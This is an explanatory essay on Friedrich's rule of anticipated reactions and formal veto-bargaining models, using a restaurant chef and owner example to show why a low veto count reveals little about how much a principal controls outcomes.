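# The rule of anticipated reactions: what a low veto count says about control

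## What is the rule of anticipated reactions?

The rule of anticipated reactions is a principle of political science about influence that leaves few visible traces. Carl Joachim Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, formulated it in 1937. People who need somebody else's approval usually try to work out beforehand what that person will refuse, and they change or drop their plans to avoid a refusal. An observer will then see few refusals, although the power to refuse may have shaped nearly everything that came up for approval. Friedrich took his example from diplomacy, but anyone who studies presidents, legislatures, courts, government agencies or any other arrangement in which one party proposes and another may say no faces the same difficulty.

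Suppose a restaurant's chef takes a menu for the week to the owner every Monday. The owner can accept it or refuse it, and if she refuses, the restaurant keeps last week's menu. The chef is a proposer, the person, body or AI system that puts forward a decision for approval. The owner is the principal, on whose behalf or under whose authority the proposer acts. Her refusal is a veto, and last week's menu is the status quo, which is whatever remains in force after a veto.

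Suppose the chef submits 52 menus in a year and the owner vetoes one, which had oysters on it. The veto rate (vetoes divided by proposals submitted) is 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. This rate leaves out menus that the chef thought of but threw away before submitting them. If he threw away ten more oyster menus because he remembered the veto, the owner's dislike of oysters ruled out eleven menus that year, but the veto rate includes only one of them.

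### Crowe's single reversal

Friedrich (1937) reached the rule in *Constitutional Government and Politics* through a larger argument about power. He stated some properties of power rather than defining it, including that every power relation mixes consent with constraint, in widely varying proportions. Influence interested him because its constraint is hard to see. He wrote that influence mostly works by changing people's conduct "without any outward appearance of change", and that the visible part is consent. He compared parliament's influence on a government with a courtesan's influence on a king, because an outsider could see little of either.

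Friedrich's example came from the British Foreign Office. Sir Eyre Crowe, a permanent official there, was once asked how much public opinion influenced the country's foreign policy. Speaking in private, he could name one instance, a dispute over Venezuela, in which opinion had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy. Friedrich argued that Crowe had forgotten how policy-making officials discussed, almost daily, how the public or Parliament would react to particular steps. Because they forecast correctly, they seldom had to retreat. Friedrich cites no minutes or memoranda for this, so a reader has to take his word for the daily forecasting. Still, the story is a reason to be careful with testimony, since Crowe, an intelligent insider with every opportunity to notice the influence, counted only the case in which it forced a reversal.

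In Friedrich's other, graver example, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, hesitated before the First World War to make clear whether Britain would fight Germany on the side of France and Russia. Grey believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that Britain would fight. The French statesman Raymond Poincaré and others later called this hesitation a major cause of the war, and Crowe bitterly opposed it at the time. Friedrich thought that Crowe was right about the policy and that Grey was right about the cabinet, and he called the result influence "of the most fatal sort". Because there was no announcement, the Liberal public had nothing to reject, and a historian counting rejections would find none. Influence by anticipation can be strong without benefiting the people who have it, and here the Liberal public presumably got nothing it wanted.

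Friedrich's rule is narrower than its name suggests. It applies to a political context with "one or more instances in which a previous decision or action is reversed". He concluded that such a context is "likely to be permeated by the influence" of whichever person or group the observer can trace the reversal to. The rule therefore requires at least one observed reversal, and even then it supports only a probable conclusion. The reversal was over Venezuela in the case of British public opinion and over the oyster menu in the case of the restaurant owner. If the record contains no reversals, the rule doesn't support a conclusion either way, so it can't be used to prove that a principal with zero vetoes is in control.

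In *Man and His Government*, a general treatise on politics published in 1963, Friedrich gave the rule its own chapter, "Influence and the Rule of Anticipated Reactions". Earlier, it had been one of several hypotheses in an opening chapter. The new chapter sits between one on rulership and one on political authority. Its title keeps the connection he made in 1937, when he presented the rule as a statement about influence, and influence as a particular form of power.

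### The trouble with measuring it

Herbert Simon addressed the problem this creates for measurement in "Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power" (1953). He treated influence as an asymmetric causal relation, in which A's behaviour changes B's but not the reverse. An observer would like to tell who influences whom from the order of events, with the command coming before the obedience, but anticipation makes that order misleading. In the restaurant, the chef drops the oysters on Sunday and the owner approves the menu on Monday, so the chef seems to decide and the owner to go along. But the chef dropped the oysters because of how he expected the owner to react on Monday, and old menus don't record that expectation.

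A few years later the difficulty became a public dispute over who governed American cities. Lukes (2005), who took part in the debate, recounts it in *Power*. In 1958 Robert Dahl of Yale complained that writers who saw a ruling elite had never checked their claim against particular decisions. He proposed a strict test. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group; there must be a fair sample of key decisions in which it wanted something that other likely groups did not; and it must regularly get its way in those decisions. Dahl then studied who won and who lost over urban renewal, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He and the researchers who followed his method found different winners on different issues, and concluded that power was widely spread.

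This method is hard to fault for scoring open fights, but Dahl's sample could include only fights that took place. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used Friedrich's rule to show that counting wins can badly mislead. Their example is a President who sends Congress only bills that most lawmakers will like, and Congress passes every one. By that count, the President dominates Congress. But he has limited each demand to what Congress would accept, so it makes little sense to credit him with power over Congress on that evidence, and if anything, Congress influenced him.

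People can behave the same way for quite different reasons. For Bachrach and Baratz, a power relation exists only if the two sides' aims conflict and the weaker side complies because it fears a sanction. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and he does. An observer could not tell from the scene alone whether he stopped because of the gun or because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. In the second case he would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too, so the sentry exercised no power over him.

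In a footnote, they also coined a companion "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where someone grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants, then discovers that he misread her or that she never meant to punish him for doing otherwise. Perhaps the owner vetoed the oysters only because they were too expensive that week, but the chef concluded that she hates shellfish and has kept mussels and crab off the menu ever since. Her one veto still affects what he cooks, and the menus are further from her tastes than they would have been without it.

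The article's broader subject was "nondecision-making", in which prevailing values, accepted rules and existing power relations can keep a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. Its example came from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town, given the pseudonym Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious complaints, but they knew that rural values dominated the community, that it settled town issues by unanimous vote, and that people without professional training held the leading posts. They kept their complaints to themselves, and no vote against them ever took place.

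An obvious objection is that nobody can observe a nondecision if it is an event that did not happen, and that a theory can never be proved wrong if every non-event counts as evidence of hidden influence. Critics added that the necessary data were hard or impossible to gather, and that even the data one could collect would not show who held power. Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated the first point. They granted that a nondecision is invisible but held that one can observe the buried issue and the customs and procedures that keep it buried. Asked how one could know why people held back without reading their minds, they answered that courts routinely infer intent from conduct. They admitted that their approach was less workable than Dahl's.

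The defence is about as strong as the evidence in each case. In Springdale, two researchers had found the complaints. Lukes says that Bachrach and Baratz, under pressure from their critics, came to accept that a researcher who finds no conflict, open or covert, has to assume the consensus is genuine. By that standard, if the chef grumbles to the waiters about oysters, a researcher may speak of the owner's influence, but if he never mentions them, the researcher has to assume that he and the owner agree. Lukes thought this conceded too much, because power might also work by securing consent in the first place, so that no conflict ever arises. He even said that power is "at its most effective when least observable". That may be true, but on its own it leaves the original objection unanswered.

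### Nagel's reply

Jack Nagel offered a solution in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975). He defined power as a causal relation, actual or potential, between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Most definitions of power, Baldwin explains in *Power and International Relations*, share an intuition that Dahl stated in 1957: A causes B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The natural way to apply that intuition is to look for some act of A's, but Nagel's definition makes A's preferences the cause. The owner therefore need not veto, threaten or even speak. She has power over the menus if they are as they are because of her tastes.

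Friedrich's rule was one motive for this line of work. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, report that Nagel made subjective expected utility central to his theory in order to explain why compliance depends on how people expect power to be exercised and not on its actual exercise. The subjective expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values a person puts on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by how likely the person thinks that outcome is. Suppose the chef values a week of oysters at 10, a week of roast chicken at 6, and another week of the old menu at 0. He is sure the owner will accept the chicken. If he thinks the chance of a veto on oysters is one half, proposing them is worth 5 to him, so he proposes chicken. He would propose oysters only if he thought the chance of a veto was below 40 per cent. His beliefs about the owner's tastes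 decide the menu, even though she does nothing.

Nagel's definition makes hidden influence testable, at least in principle, because preferences and outcomes can both leave evidence even when no visible act connects them. A researcher can ask whether the menus would have been different if the owner had liked different food. Answering that counterfactual takes work, but so does supporting any causal claim. The researcher needs to know the owner's tastes from some source other than the menus she approved, since otherwise the reasoning is circular. Baldwin also quotes Nagel's remark that saying only "X has power" is like saying only "X causes". The claim has to name the scope of the power (which parts of behaviour the actor affects) and its domain (whose behaviour). Friedrich's own wording is loose on this point. A veto of oysters is decent evidence of the owner's influence over shellfish, and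 perhaps over expensive ingredients generally, but poor evidence of her influence over the puddings. Similarly, the Venezuela affair alone hardly establishes how far British opinion shaped policy towards Germany.

Nagel's definition does not make the veto count more informative. Preferences and outcomes can match without one causing the other, and a veto count measures neither.

### Four ways to get a count near zero

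Suppose a second year goes by in the restaurant and the owner approves all 52 menus. Quite different kitchens could have produced that record.

The owner and the chef may simply like the same food, so that the dishes he would have cooked anyway suit her. In passages quoted in *Power and luck* (2012), the political theorist Brian Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and measures power by how much opposition an actor could overcome. By these definitions, an owner whose chef shares her tastes is lucky. She may also be powerful, since her veto would presumably work if she needed it, but nothing that year tested this. Lukes's doubt about consensus applies here too, because if she hired the chef young and spent ten years praising some dishes and frowning at others, their agreement is partly her doing.

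Alternatively, the chef may want to cook something else but hold back. Changing or withholding a proposal because one expects a veto is called anticipatory compliance. This is the case Friedrich had in mind, and the owner's preferences are causing the menus in Nagel's sense, provided the chef has read them correctly. In the limiting case in formal bargaining models, a proposer who knows the principal's preferences exactly never meets a veto. The chef can expect a veto without ever having had a menu refused. According to Samuel and Zelditch, people form expectations about power not only from direct experience but also from others' reports, from dealings with similar people, and from the traditions they grow up in about how such people behave. A new chef whose predecessor warned him about the oysters will leave them out from the first week. That would be influence without the owner ever having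 reversed him, a situation Friedrich's rule doesn't address. Samuel and Zelditch also hold that power becomes less visible as it settles down, with fewer orders, threats and penalties, though they present this as an intuition from their own observations. Whether a veto keeps its force through years of disuse is a separate question.

The owner may also have stopped reading the menus and just sign them on Monday morning with the fuel and laundry bills. Disengagement, meaning approval without examination, produces the same 52 approvals out of 52, but her preferences affect the menus only while the chef wrongly believes she still reads them. Disengagement can easily develop from agreement or compliance. After a year of menus she liked, reading the next one must seem a poor use of her morning.

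Finally, the chef may be hiding what he plans to serve. He wants oysters, knows the owner would refuse them, and writes "seafood of the day". The owner reads every line and approves what she reads. Bachrach and Baratz would call this manipulation, in which one side disguises the nature of what it demands. They classed it with force rather than power because the person being manipulated has no real choice. Manipulation is awkwardly close to anticipatory compliance, because both chefs have studied the owner and correctly predict her veto, but this chef changes the description instead of the food.

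## Why would a well-informed proposer never be vetoed?

A chef who knows exactly which menus the owner would refuse has no reason to submit one. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built the standard model of this situation while studying local votes on public spending. At the time, 22 American states required a referendum on local school taxes and budgets. A school superintendent with the sole right to write the proposal has no competitor, so economists' usual assumption that competition between candidates would push spending to the level the median voter wanted doesn't apply. Residents can only choose between the superintendent's figure and whatever the law prescribes if they vote it down, so they can't hold out for the budget they would like best.

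Political scientists later adapted the model to Congress and the president. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) sets out the version used here and lists other situations with the same structure, including a treaty that a legislature may reject but not amend, and a subordinate who brings a superior an alternative to current policy.

### One line and one offer

Suppose every possible menu lies on a line from plain food on the left to adventurous food on the right. Last week's menu, the status quo, is at q. The owner's ideal point, the menu she likes best, is p, and the chef's is c. Each judges a menu only by its distance from their own ideal point, so the owner's utility from a menu x is −|x − p|. For now, let q lie to the left of both p and c, so that both want more adventurous food than last week's. Both know all three positions.

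The chef makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, b. If the owner accepts it, the restaurant serves b. If she vetoes it, the restaurant serves q again.

We can solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first, in this case the owner's. She accepts b if it is at least as close to her ideal point p as last week's menu q is, that is, if |b − p| ≤ |q − p|. Last week's menu falls short of her ideal point by p − q, so she will also accept a menu that overshoots it by up to p − q. The most adventurous menu she will accept is therefore p + (p − q), or 2p − q. Her acceptance set (all the proposals she likes at least as well as the status quo) runs from q to 2p − q.

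The chef can do this arithmetic too. He looks for the menu in her acceptance set that is closest to his own ideal point. If c is in the set, he offers c, and if c lies beyond it, he goes as far as she will let him and offers 2p − q. His best offer is the smaller of the two:

b* = min(c, 2p − q)

If the owner's ideal point is at or to the left of q, last week's menu, she will reject anything to the right of q, and the chef wants nothing to the left of it. Cameron and McCarty assume that any proposal takes at least a little effort, so the chef proposes nothing.

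The owner is indifferent at 2p − q, and in this model she accepts. In Miller's *Veto Games* (2000), the proposer stops just short of that point, which makes no practical difference.

### Three owners, no vetoes

Last week's menu is at 0 and the chef's ideal point is at 1. If the owner had no veto, the chef would serve 1 whatever the owner thought. The table shows what happens when three different owners have a veto.

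| Owner's ideal point | Chef's offer | Menu served | Her distance from last week's menu | Her distance from the menu served | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.2 | none | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Cameron and McCarty call the case with the owner at 0.4 the compromising regime, because the chef has to give up some of what he wants. In the accommodating regime, with the owner at 0.6, the chef can offer his own favourite because the owner would accept anything up to 1.2. In the recalcitrant regime, with the owner at −0.2, no proposal suits both of them. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) applies the same labels to presidents. An accommodator would accept Congress's ideal policy, a compromiser would accept only something short of it, and a recalcitrant president would accept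 nothing that Congress prefers to the status quo.

The veto changes the menu from 1 to 0.8 in the first row and from 1 to 0 in the third, and has no effect in the second. The veto count is zero in every row. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the extent of veto power can't be inferred from the frequency of vetoes. This is true within the model, because the count stays at zero however much the veto changes the menu. Real presidents do veto bills, mostly because Congress is uncertain what they will accept, so outside the model the count carries some information, though not about how far the veto has moved policy.

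Models of other conflicts have the same feature. Cameron and Gibson (2020), in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, compare vetoes with strikes, lawsuits and wars. If a union and an employer both knew exactly what wage a strike would lead to, they could agree on that wage at once and avoid the strike. The union's power to strike would still affect the wage, even though nobody walked out.

Miller shows how much this depends on the chef's foresight. Suppose a naive chef ignores the owner's tastes and always submits 1. The owners at 0.4 and −0.2 each veto it, because 1 is further from their ideal points than 0 is. Two of the three owners now cast vetoes, although their tastes and powers are the same as before. Once the chef looks ahead, the vetoes disappear, and Miller writes that the veto's influence then works "entirely through the 'rule of anticipated reactions.'"

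The owner at 0.4 gains nothing from the chef's foresight. The naive chef left her with last week's menu, 0.4 away from what she wanted, and the foresighted chef serves her a menu 0.4 away on the other side. The new menu is only 0.2 from the chef's ideal point, while last week's was a full unit away. The chef therefore gets the whole benefit, although a fall in the veto count can make a proposer look more considerate.

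### Counting rolls instead

If the veto count is uninformative, one can count "rolls" instead. Legislative scholars use this term for when a proposal passes that a given person likes less than the status quo, and the roll rate is how often this happens. Without a veto, the chef would serve 1 to all three owners. Two of them would have preferred last week's menu, so there would be two rolls out of three, compared with none when there is a veto. Cameron and McCarty accordingly predict that proposals a president opposes will pass less often when he has a veto than when he lacks one.

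A restaurant owner who reads the menus can never suffer a roll, because she can refuse anything worse than the status quo. A president can suffer one, because Congress may override his veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The model treats Congress as a single chamber and accounts for overrides by adding a player, the override pivot. If the legislators are lined up from left to right by their ideal points and the president is on the left, the pivot is the member with a third of the legislature to her left. An override succeeds only if she supports it.

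Suppose the status quo is still 0 and Congress still wants 1, but the president is at 0.2 and the pivot at 0.3. The president would accept bills up to 0.4. The pivot prefers any bill up to 0.6 to the status quo, so Congress passes 0.6, which would survive a veto. Cameron and McCarty assume that the president signs it, since losing an override vote would presumably cost him something. The bill is twice as far from his ideal point as the law it replaces, yet the veto count is still zero. This cannot happen to a president who sits between the pivot and Congress, because he would accept any bill that could survive his veto.

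The roll rate is a better measure than the veto count, but it is harder to use because an observer has to know where the principal stood on each proposal and on the status quo. Cameron and McCarty also warn, crediting the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, that comparing principals with and without a veto assumes they face similar status quos, and over time they may not. If the owner at 0.4 has no veto, the chef serves 1 in the first week and she suffers a roll. The status quo is then 1, which is what the chef wants, so he proposes nothing further. Her roll rate from the second week onwards is zero, just as it would be with a veto, even though the chef is getting his way completely.

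Researchers also can't compare presidents who have the veto with presidents who don't. As Cameron remarks in *The Presidential Veto*, a survey of research on the subject, no president has ever lacked the power. The closest substitute is a period in which presidents supposedly limited their use of it. Many historians hold that, until Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, a norm confined the veto to bills that were unconstitutional, badly drafted or an intrusion on the executive. George Washington vetoed only two bills. If Congress could count on that restraint, it could have ignored the early presidents' views on policy, and we would expect it to have passed more bills that they opposed.

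McCarty tested this in a draft paper, *Presidential Vetoes in the Early Republic* (2002). Vetoes were rarer before 1829, even after he allowed for other likely causes, but bills that the president opposed were no more likely to pass the House of Representatives than they were later. McCarty concluded that vetoes had become more frequent while presidents' effect on legislation had stayed about the same. Bills that pass the House don't always become law, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one. Still, the results are what we would expect if early Congresses took the president's likely reaction into account, and a historian who judged early presidents by their veto counts would have underestimated their influence.

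### A floor under the principal

The distances in the table suggest that the veto's unseen influence is more modest than it has looked so far. The owner at 0.4 is exactly as far from the menu she gets as from the menu she already had. The same is true whenever the chef has to compromise, because he concedes just enough to get her signature. He offers 2p − q, which is p − q away from her ideal point, the same distance as the status quo.

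McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, concluded that the veto by itself gives presidents little influence over legislation. They thought this fitted the arguments of the Constitution's framers, who expected the veto to give the president only a small legislative role. It fits less well with the large role that modern presidents seem to play, and McCarty and Poole considered whether presidents might get their influence in other ways, such as by setting Congress's agenda.

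Cameron and McCarty stress instead that the veto pulls policy away from what Congress wants. The two claims are compatible because they use different baselines. With a veto, the owner at 0.4 ends up 0.4 from her ideal point rather than 0.6, but she is no better off than she was with last week's menu. A veto stops the proposer from making the principal worse off than she already is, but it doesn't let her choose the outcome.

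Her tastes still affect the outcome. If her ideal point moved from 0.4 to 0.3, the chef's offer would drop from 0.8 to 0.6. Jack Nagel defines power as preferences causing outcomes, so by his definition she has power over the menu. But the new menu is always as far above her ideal point as the old one was below it, so she is no better off than under the status quo.

The only owner who does better than last week's menu is the one at 0.6, and she would have got the same menu without a veto. She is lucky, in Brian Barry's sense, that the chef wants something near what she wants. The veto doesn't help an owner who is more adventurous than the chef. If her ideal point were 3, he would still offer 1, and she would accept it because the alternative is 0. Cameron and McCarty report that Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins (1988) found this asymmetry in federal spending, where the veto gave presidents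 a lot of influence when they wanted to cut budgets and much less when they wanted to raise them.

The floor depends on the status quo. If last week's menu had been at 0.3, the chef could have offered the owner at 0.4 no more than 0.5. If it had been at −0.1, he could have offered up to 0.9. Romer and Rosenthal's main result was that the worse the status quo, the more a proposer gains from controlling the offer. In their example, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge, which means demolishing the old one. The worse the old bridge's condition, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved, even though under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge wouldn't depend on the condition of the old one.

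Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off when a school superintendent can levy some taxes without their approval. Suppose the decisive voter in a district wants to spend $4 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If a "no" vote would close the schools, the superintendent can get $8 million. If the law lets the district spend $3 million without a vote, he can get only $5 million. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted that "zero-base budgeting" would restrain spending. This reform, then before Congress, would have made federal programmes justify their whole budgets every five years. Few legislators would let an important programme lose all its funding, so its agency could use that prospect to get more.

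Primo (2002), in *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, found that a principal can't do better by holding out, even when the proposer can make another offer. In the restaurant, this means the owner gains nothing by vetoing the first menu in the hope of one closer to 0.4. Suppose there are two weeks, and whatever the owner accepts in the first stays on the menu for both. In the second week the chef has no reason to offer her anything better than 0.8. If the owner holds out, she has the old menu for the first week and the new one for the second, each 0.4 from her ideal point. If she accepts 0.8 at once, she is also 0.4 away in both weeks, so the chef offers 0.8 at the start and she takes it. Primo showed that the result is the same for any number of rounds, and however patient or impatient the two sides are. It does depend on the proposer knowing the principal's ideal point. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner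 (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found that repeated offers can change the outcome when he is unsure of it.

The owner would do better if she could bind herself in advance. Miller considers a president who can commit himself, before Congress acts, to sign some bills and veto all others. In the restaurant, the owner would announce that she will veto anything beyond 0.4. If the chef believes her, he has to choose between 0.4 and last week's menu, and he offers 0.4, her ideal. But he has reason to doubt her, because he knows that if he submits 0.7 anyway, she is better off accepting it than going back to 0. If she could make her commitment credible, she would get her ideal menu every time, and her veto count would still be zero.

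## Why do vetoes happen at all?

Cameron and Gibson count 167 bills that American presidents vetoed between 1975 and 2018. If Congress had known exactly what the president would refuse, and had only wanted its bills to become law, it would have sent him none of them.

Some vetoes may come from irritation. In the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Cameron and McCarty report that people sometimes refuse stingy splits, although a little money is better than none. An owner offered a menu exactly as far from her tastes as last week's might be annoyed enough to refuse it too. But the ultimatum game differs from veto bargaining in important ways, and in 2004 Cameron and McCarty knew of little or no experimental work on vetoes themselves.

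Most theorists have looked instead at what the proposer doesn't know. Incomplete information means that one side is uncertain of the other's preferences. Cameron and Gibson argue that a veto requires both disagreement and incomplete information. They argue similarly that nationalism may have been necessary for the First World War but was not sufficient.

### A gamble on a new owner

Suppose the chef must submit a menu to a new owner he has never met. Last week's menu is at 0, and the chef's ideal point is at 1. In Cameron and McCarty's example, the principal (here, the owner) is one of two types. A moderate owner has her ideal point at m = 0.6, and an extreme owner has hers at e = 0.25, where "extreme" only means further from the chef. The chef thinks the owner is extreme with probability π, and he can make one offer.

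Since last week's menu is at 0, either owner will accept anything up to twice her ideal point. That is 0.5 for the extreme owner and 1.2 for the moderate one. The chef therefore has two sensible offers. The safe one is 0.5, which both types would accept and which leaves him 0.5 from his ideal point. The risky one is 1, his favourite. A moderate owner would accept it, but an extreme owner would veto it and leave him with last week's menu, a full unit away. His expected distance from his ideal point if he takes the risk is

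(1 − π) × 0 + π × 1 = π

so he offers 1 if π is below 0.5, and 0.5 if π is above it.

| Chance that the owner is extreme | Chef's offer | Veto rate | Menu a moderate owner gets | Menu an extreme owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These rates are averages across many restaurants with new owners, where the chefs judge the odds correctly. The veto rate rises with the share of extreme owners until that share reaches one half, then drops to zero because the chefs stop gambling.

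Very low veto rates occur both when the principal restrains the proposer a lot and when she hardly restrains him at all. In the first row, the veto rate is 2 per cent and the veto has no effect on what the chef proposes. In the last row, the rate is zero, and the veto makes him give up half the distance between last week's menu and the one he wants.

The threshold depends on how far apart the two sides are. When a moderate owner would accept the chef's favourite and an extreme owner wouldn't, it equals (c + q − 2e)/(c − q), where c is the chef's ideal point and q is last week's menu. A chef with an ideal point of 0.8 would take the risk only if π were below 0.375, and a chef at 0.5 wouldn't need to take one. Cameron and McCarty therefore predict more vetoes when the two sides expect to disagree more. A falling veto rate could mean that proposer and principal have come to want similar things,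 or that the proposer has become more afraid of a refusal.

### What a principal loses when the proposer learns

After a few months the chef will probably have worked out which type of owner he has. He will then offer 1 to a moderate owner and 0.5 to an extreme one, and neither will veto.

A chef who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a moderate owner is extreme plays safe and serves 0.5, only 0.1 from her ideal point. Once he learns that she is moderate, he serves 1, which is 0.4 away. She loses most of what his caution gave her, but the veto rate does not reflect this loss because it is zero both before and after.

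If the chefs start from 40 per cent instead, learning does show up in the record, because the veto rate falls to zero. As with the naive chef who learned to look ahead, the chefs get the whole benefit. Their average distance from their own ideal point falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The extreme owners get 0.5, which they like no better than last week's menu, and the moderate owners get 1 as before.

Not every principal loses in this way. An owner with her ideal point at 0.9 would much rather have 1 than 0.5, so she gains when the chef stops fearing her. In this example, an owner loses if she would accept the chef's favourite if she had to but her ideal point is below 0.75, and so closer to 0.5 than to 1.

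A moderate principal therefore has a reason to seem extreme. She can threaten a veto beforehand, or refuse one proposal to get better terms on later, unrelated ones. She can also refuse a proposal in the hope of getting a better version of it.

### Haggling

If the chef can try again after a veto, he may open with the menu he wants and concede later. Suppose that after a veto, bargaining breaks down with probability ρ, perhaps because the suppliers need their orders, and last week's menu stays. Otherwise he makes a second and final offer. Cameron and McCarty work out when haggling is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. The chef offers 1 first and 0.5 after a veto.

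For this to work, a moderate owner has to accept the first menu. If she does, she is 0.4 from her ideal point. If she vetoes it, she gets either 0.5, which is 0.1 away, with probability 1 − ρ, or last week's menu, which is 0.6 away, with probability ρ. Her expected distance after a veto is 0.1 + 0.5ρ, so she accepts the first menu only if ρ is at least 0.6. An extreme owner vetoes 1 and accepts 0.5, so the chef learns from the first veto which owner he has.

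The chef does better by haggling than by offering 0.5 straight away if π is at most 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.625 when ρ is 0.6. If π is 0.6 and he can make only one offer, he would offer 0.5 and never meet a veto. If he can make a second offer, he opens with 1, and 60 per cent of owners veto it, even though their tastes and powers are the same as before. The moderate owners are worse off, since they now get 1 rather than 0.5.

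If bargaining is less likely to break down than that, a moderate owner may veto a menu that she prefers to last week's, so that the chef takes her for an extreme owner and offers her 0.5. Such a strategic veto makes bargaining harder for the chef, because he can no longer be sure that an owner who vetoes a menu prefers last week's.

Strategic vetoes make sense only while there is time for another offer. Cameron and McCarty therefore predict that presidents will veto fewer important bills towards the end of a legislative session. Congress anticipates this and sends tougher bills, but not tough enough to keep the number of vetoes up. In that case the veto rate falls while bills get worse for the president. They also predict more vetoes of important bills than of minor ones, because Congress is more likely to bring an important bill back. According to their review, Charles Cameron's book *Veto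 Bargaining* (2000) found strong support in post-war data for the deadline effect and for concessions after a veto.

In these examples the chef gets at most two tries. Ali and colleagues let the offers continue indefinitely, with both sides patient. They start from a conjecture by the economist Ronald Coase about a seller who can't commit to a price and will cut it whenever a customer holds out. Patient customers know this and wait, so he ends up charging everyone about what the least eager customer would pay. A chef who starts at 1 and concedes a little after each veto has the same problem. Ali and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the owner gets approximately her ideal point, unless it is too close to last week's menu. Primo showed that holding out gains her nothing if the chef knows her tastes. Here she benefits from his ignorance, but she needs her veto to do so.

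However, they also find equilibria in which the chef, by "leapfrogging", does as well as if he could commit in advance to a whole series of offers. Suppose the owner's ideal point is either 0.4 or 0.7. The chef could offer 0.8, which both would accept. Or he could start with a menu at about 0.4. The owner at 0.4 gets what she wants and accepts. The owner at 0.7 finds it too plain and vetoes it, and the chef, who now knows her tastes, offers her 1 and refuses to move. This beats offering 0.8 if he thinks the owner is more than twice as likely to be at 0.7 as at 0.4. Leapfrogging wouldn't work for a seller, because a low first price would appeal to every customer, including those willing to pay more.

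The result requires patient players and some technical assumptions about their preferences and about the chef's beliefs, which many common probability distributions satisfy. Ali and colleagues conclude that "norms" may determine which equilibrium prevails. Their result also shows that a proposal can be vetoed for not going far enough, as when the owner at 0.7 vetoed a menu, so a veto doesn't necessarily mean that the proposer went too far. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) studies the same kind of learning when a group of voters holds the veto and the agenda-setter revises each rejected proposal until they approve one.

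### Choosing what the other side knows

The owner could show the chef some evidence of her tastes, such as the bills from her favourite restaurants, instead of leaving him to guess. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) models a principal whose statements must be true but may be vague. The proposer always wants to go further, so a principal who reveals her exact ideal point gets an offer no better for her than the status quo. She may gain, however, by revealing only some information about it.

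Suppose the owner's ideal point is 0.4 and the chef thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each step towards adventurous food is worth the same to him. If she says nothing, his best offer is 1, which she vetoes. If she proves that her ideal point is 0.4, he offers 0.8, which is as far from her ideal point as last week's menu. But if she proves only that it is no higher than 0.5, his best offer is 0.5, which is 0.1 from her ideal point.

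If all owners stay silent, half of them veto. If each proves only which half of the line she is on, a quarter veto. If they all reveal everything, none do. The owner at 0.4 does best when the veto rate is 25 per cent, and she gains nothing when it falls from there to zero.

The proposer may also control what the principal knows. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) consider a principal who is unsure of her own ideal point and a proposer who can choose what evidence to show her. Their example is an interest group that both drafts a bill and briefs the politician who must approve it. In the restaurant example, the owner might never have tried this kind of cooking, and the chef can arrange a tasting.

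Suppose the owner's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and both sides' dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal points. She then accepts a menu if it is at most twice what she expects her ideal point to be. Without a tasting, she expects it to be 0 and accepts nothing new. If she learned exactly what she liked from a thorough tasting, and the chef couldn't see the result, his best offer would be 2/3. She would accept it only if her ideal point were above 1/3, so the chance of a veto would be two thirds.

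The chef can do better with a less informative tasting that tells the owner only whether her ideal point is above −1/3. If it is, she expects it to be about 1/3, the midpoint between −1/3 and 1, and she accepts 2/3. The menu is the same as before, but the veto rate falls from two thirds to one third. The difference comes entirely from owners between −1/3 and 1/3, who approve a menu they would have refused if they had known their own tastes. If the chef can see how the tasting went before he writes the menu, he gets the same result with no vetoes, because he doesn't propose anything to the owners who would refuse.

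Kim and colleagues find that a proposer gains by supplying information only if the principal might turn out to be on the opposite side of the status quo from the proposer, here below 0. They also find that vetoes become rarer both when the proposer is more averse to risk, and so proposes less, and when the principal's tastes are probably closer to the proposer's, so that the proposer proposes more. Telling which has happened requires looking at the proposals, and even that may not be enough if the principal can't evaluate some of them. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) examines this form of veto bargaining.

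### Vetoes staged for voters

All of these proposers want the principal to say yes. Friedrich's rule also assumes this, since people change their plans to avoid a refusal only if a refusal would hurt them. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty 2000) considers negotiators who are also sending signals to a third party. Congress and the president know each other's preferences, but voters are unsure of the president's. When his views are far from the voters', Congress may prefer to pass a popular bill that he will veto, instead of a modest one that he would sign, to show voters how much he disagrees with them.

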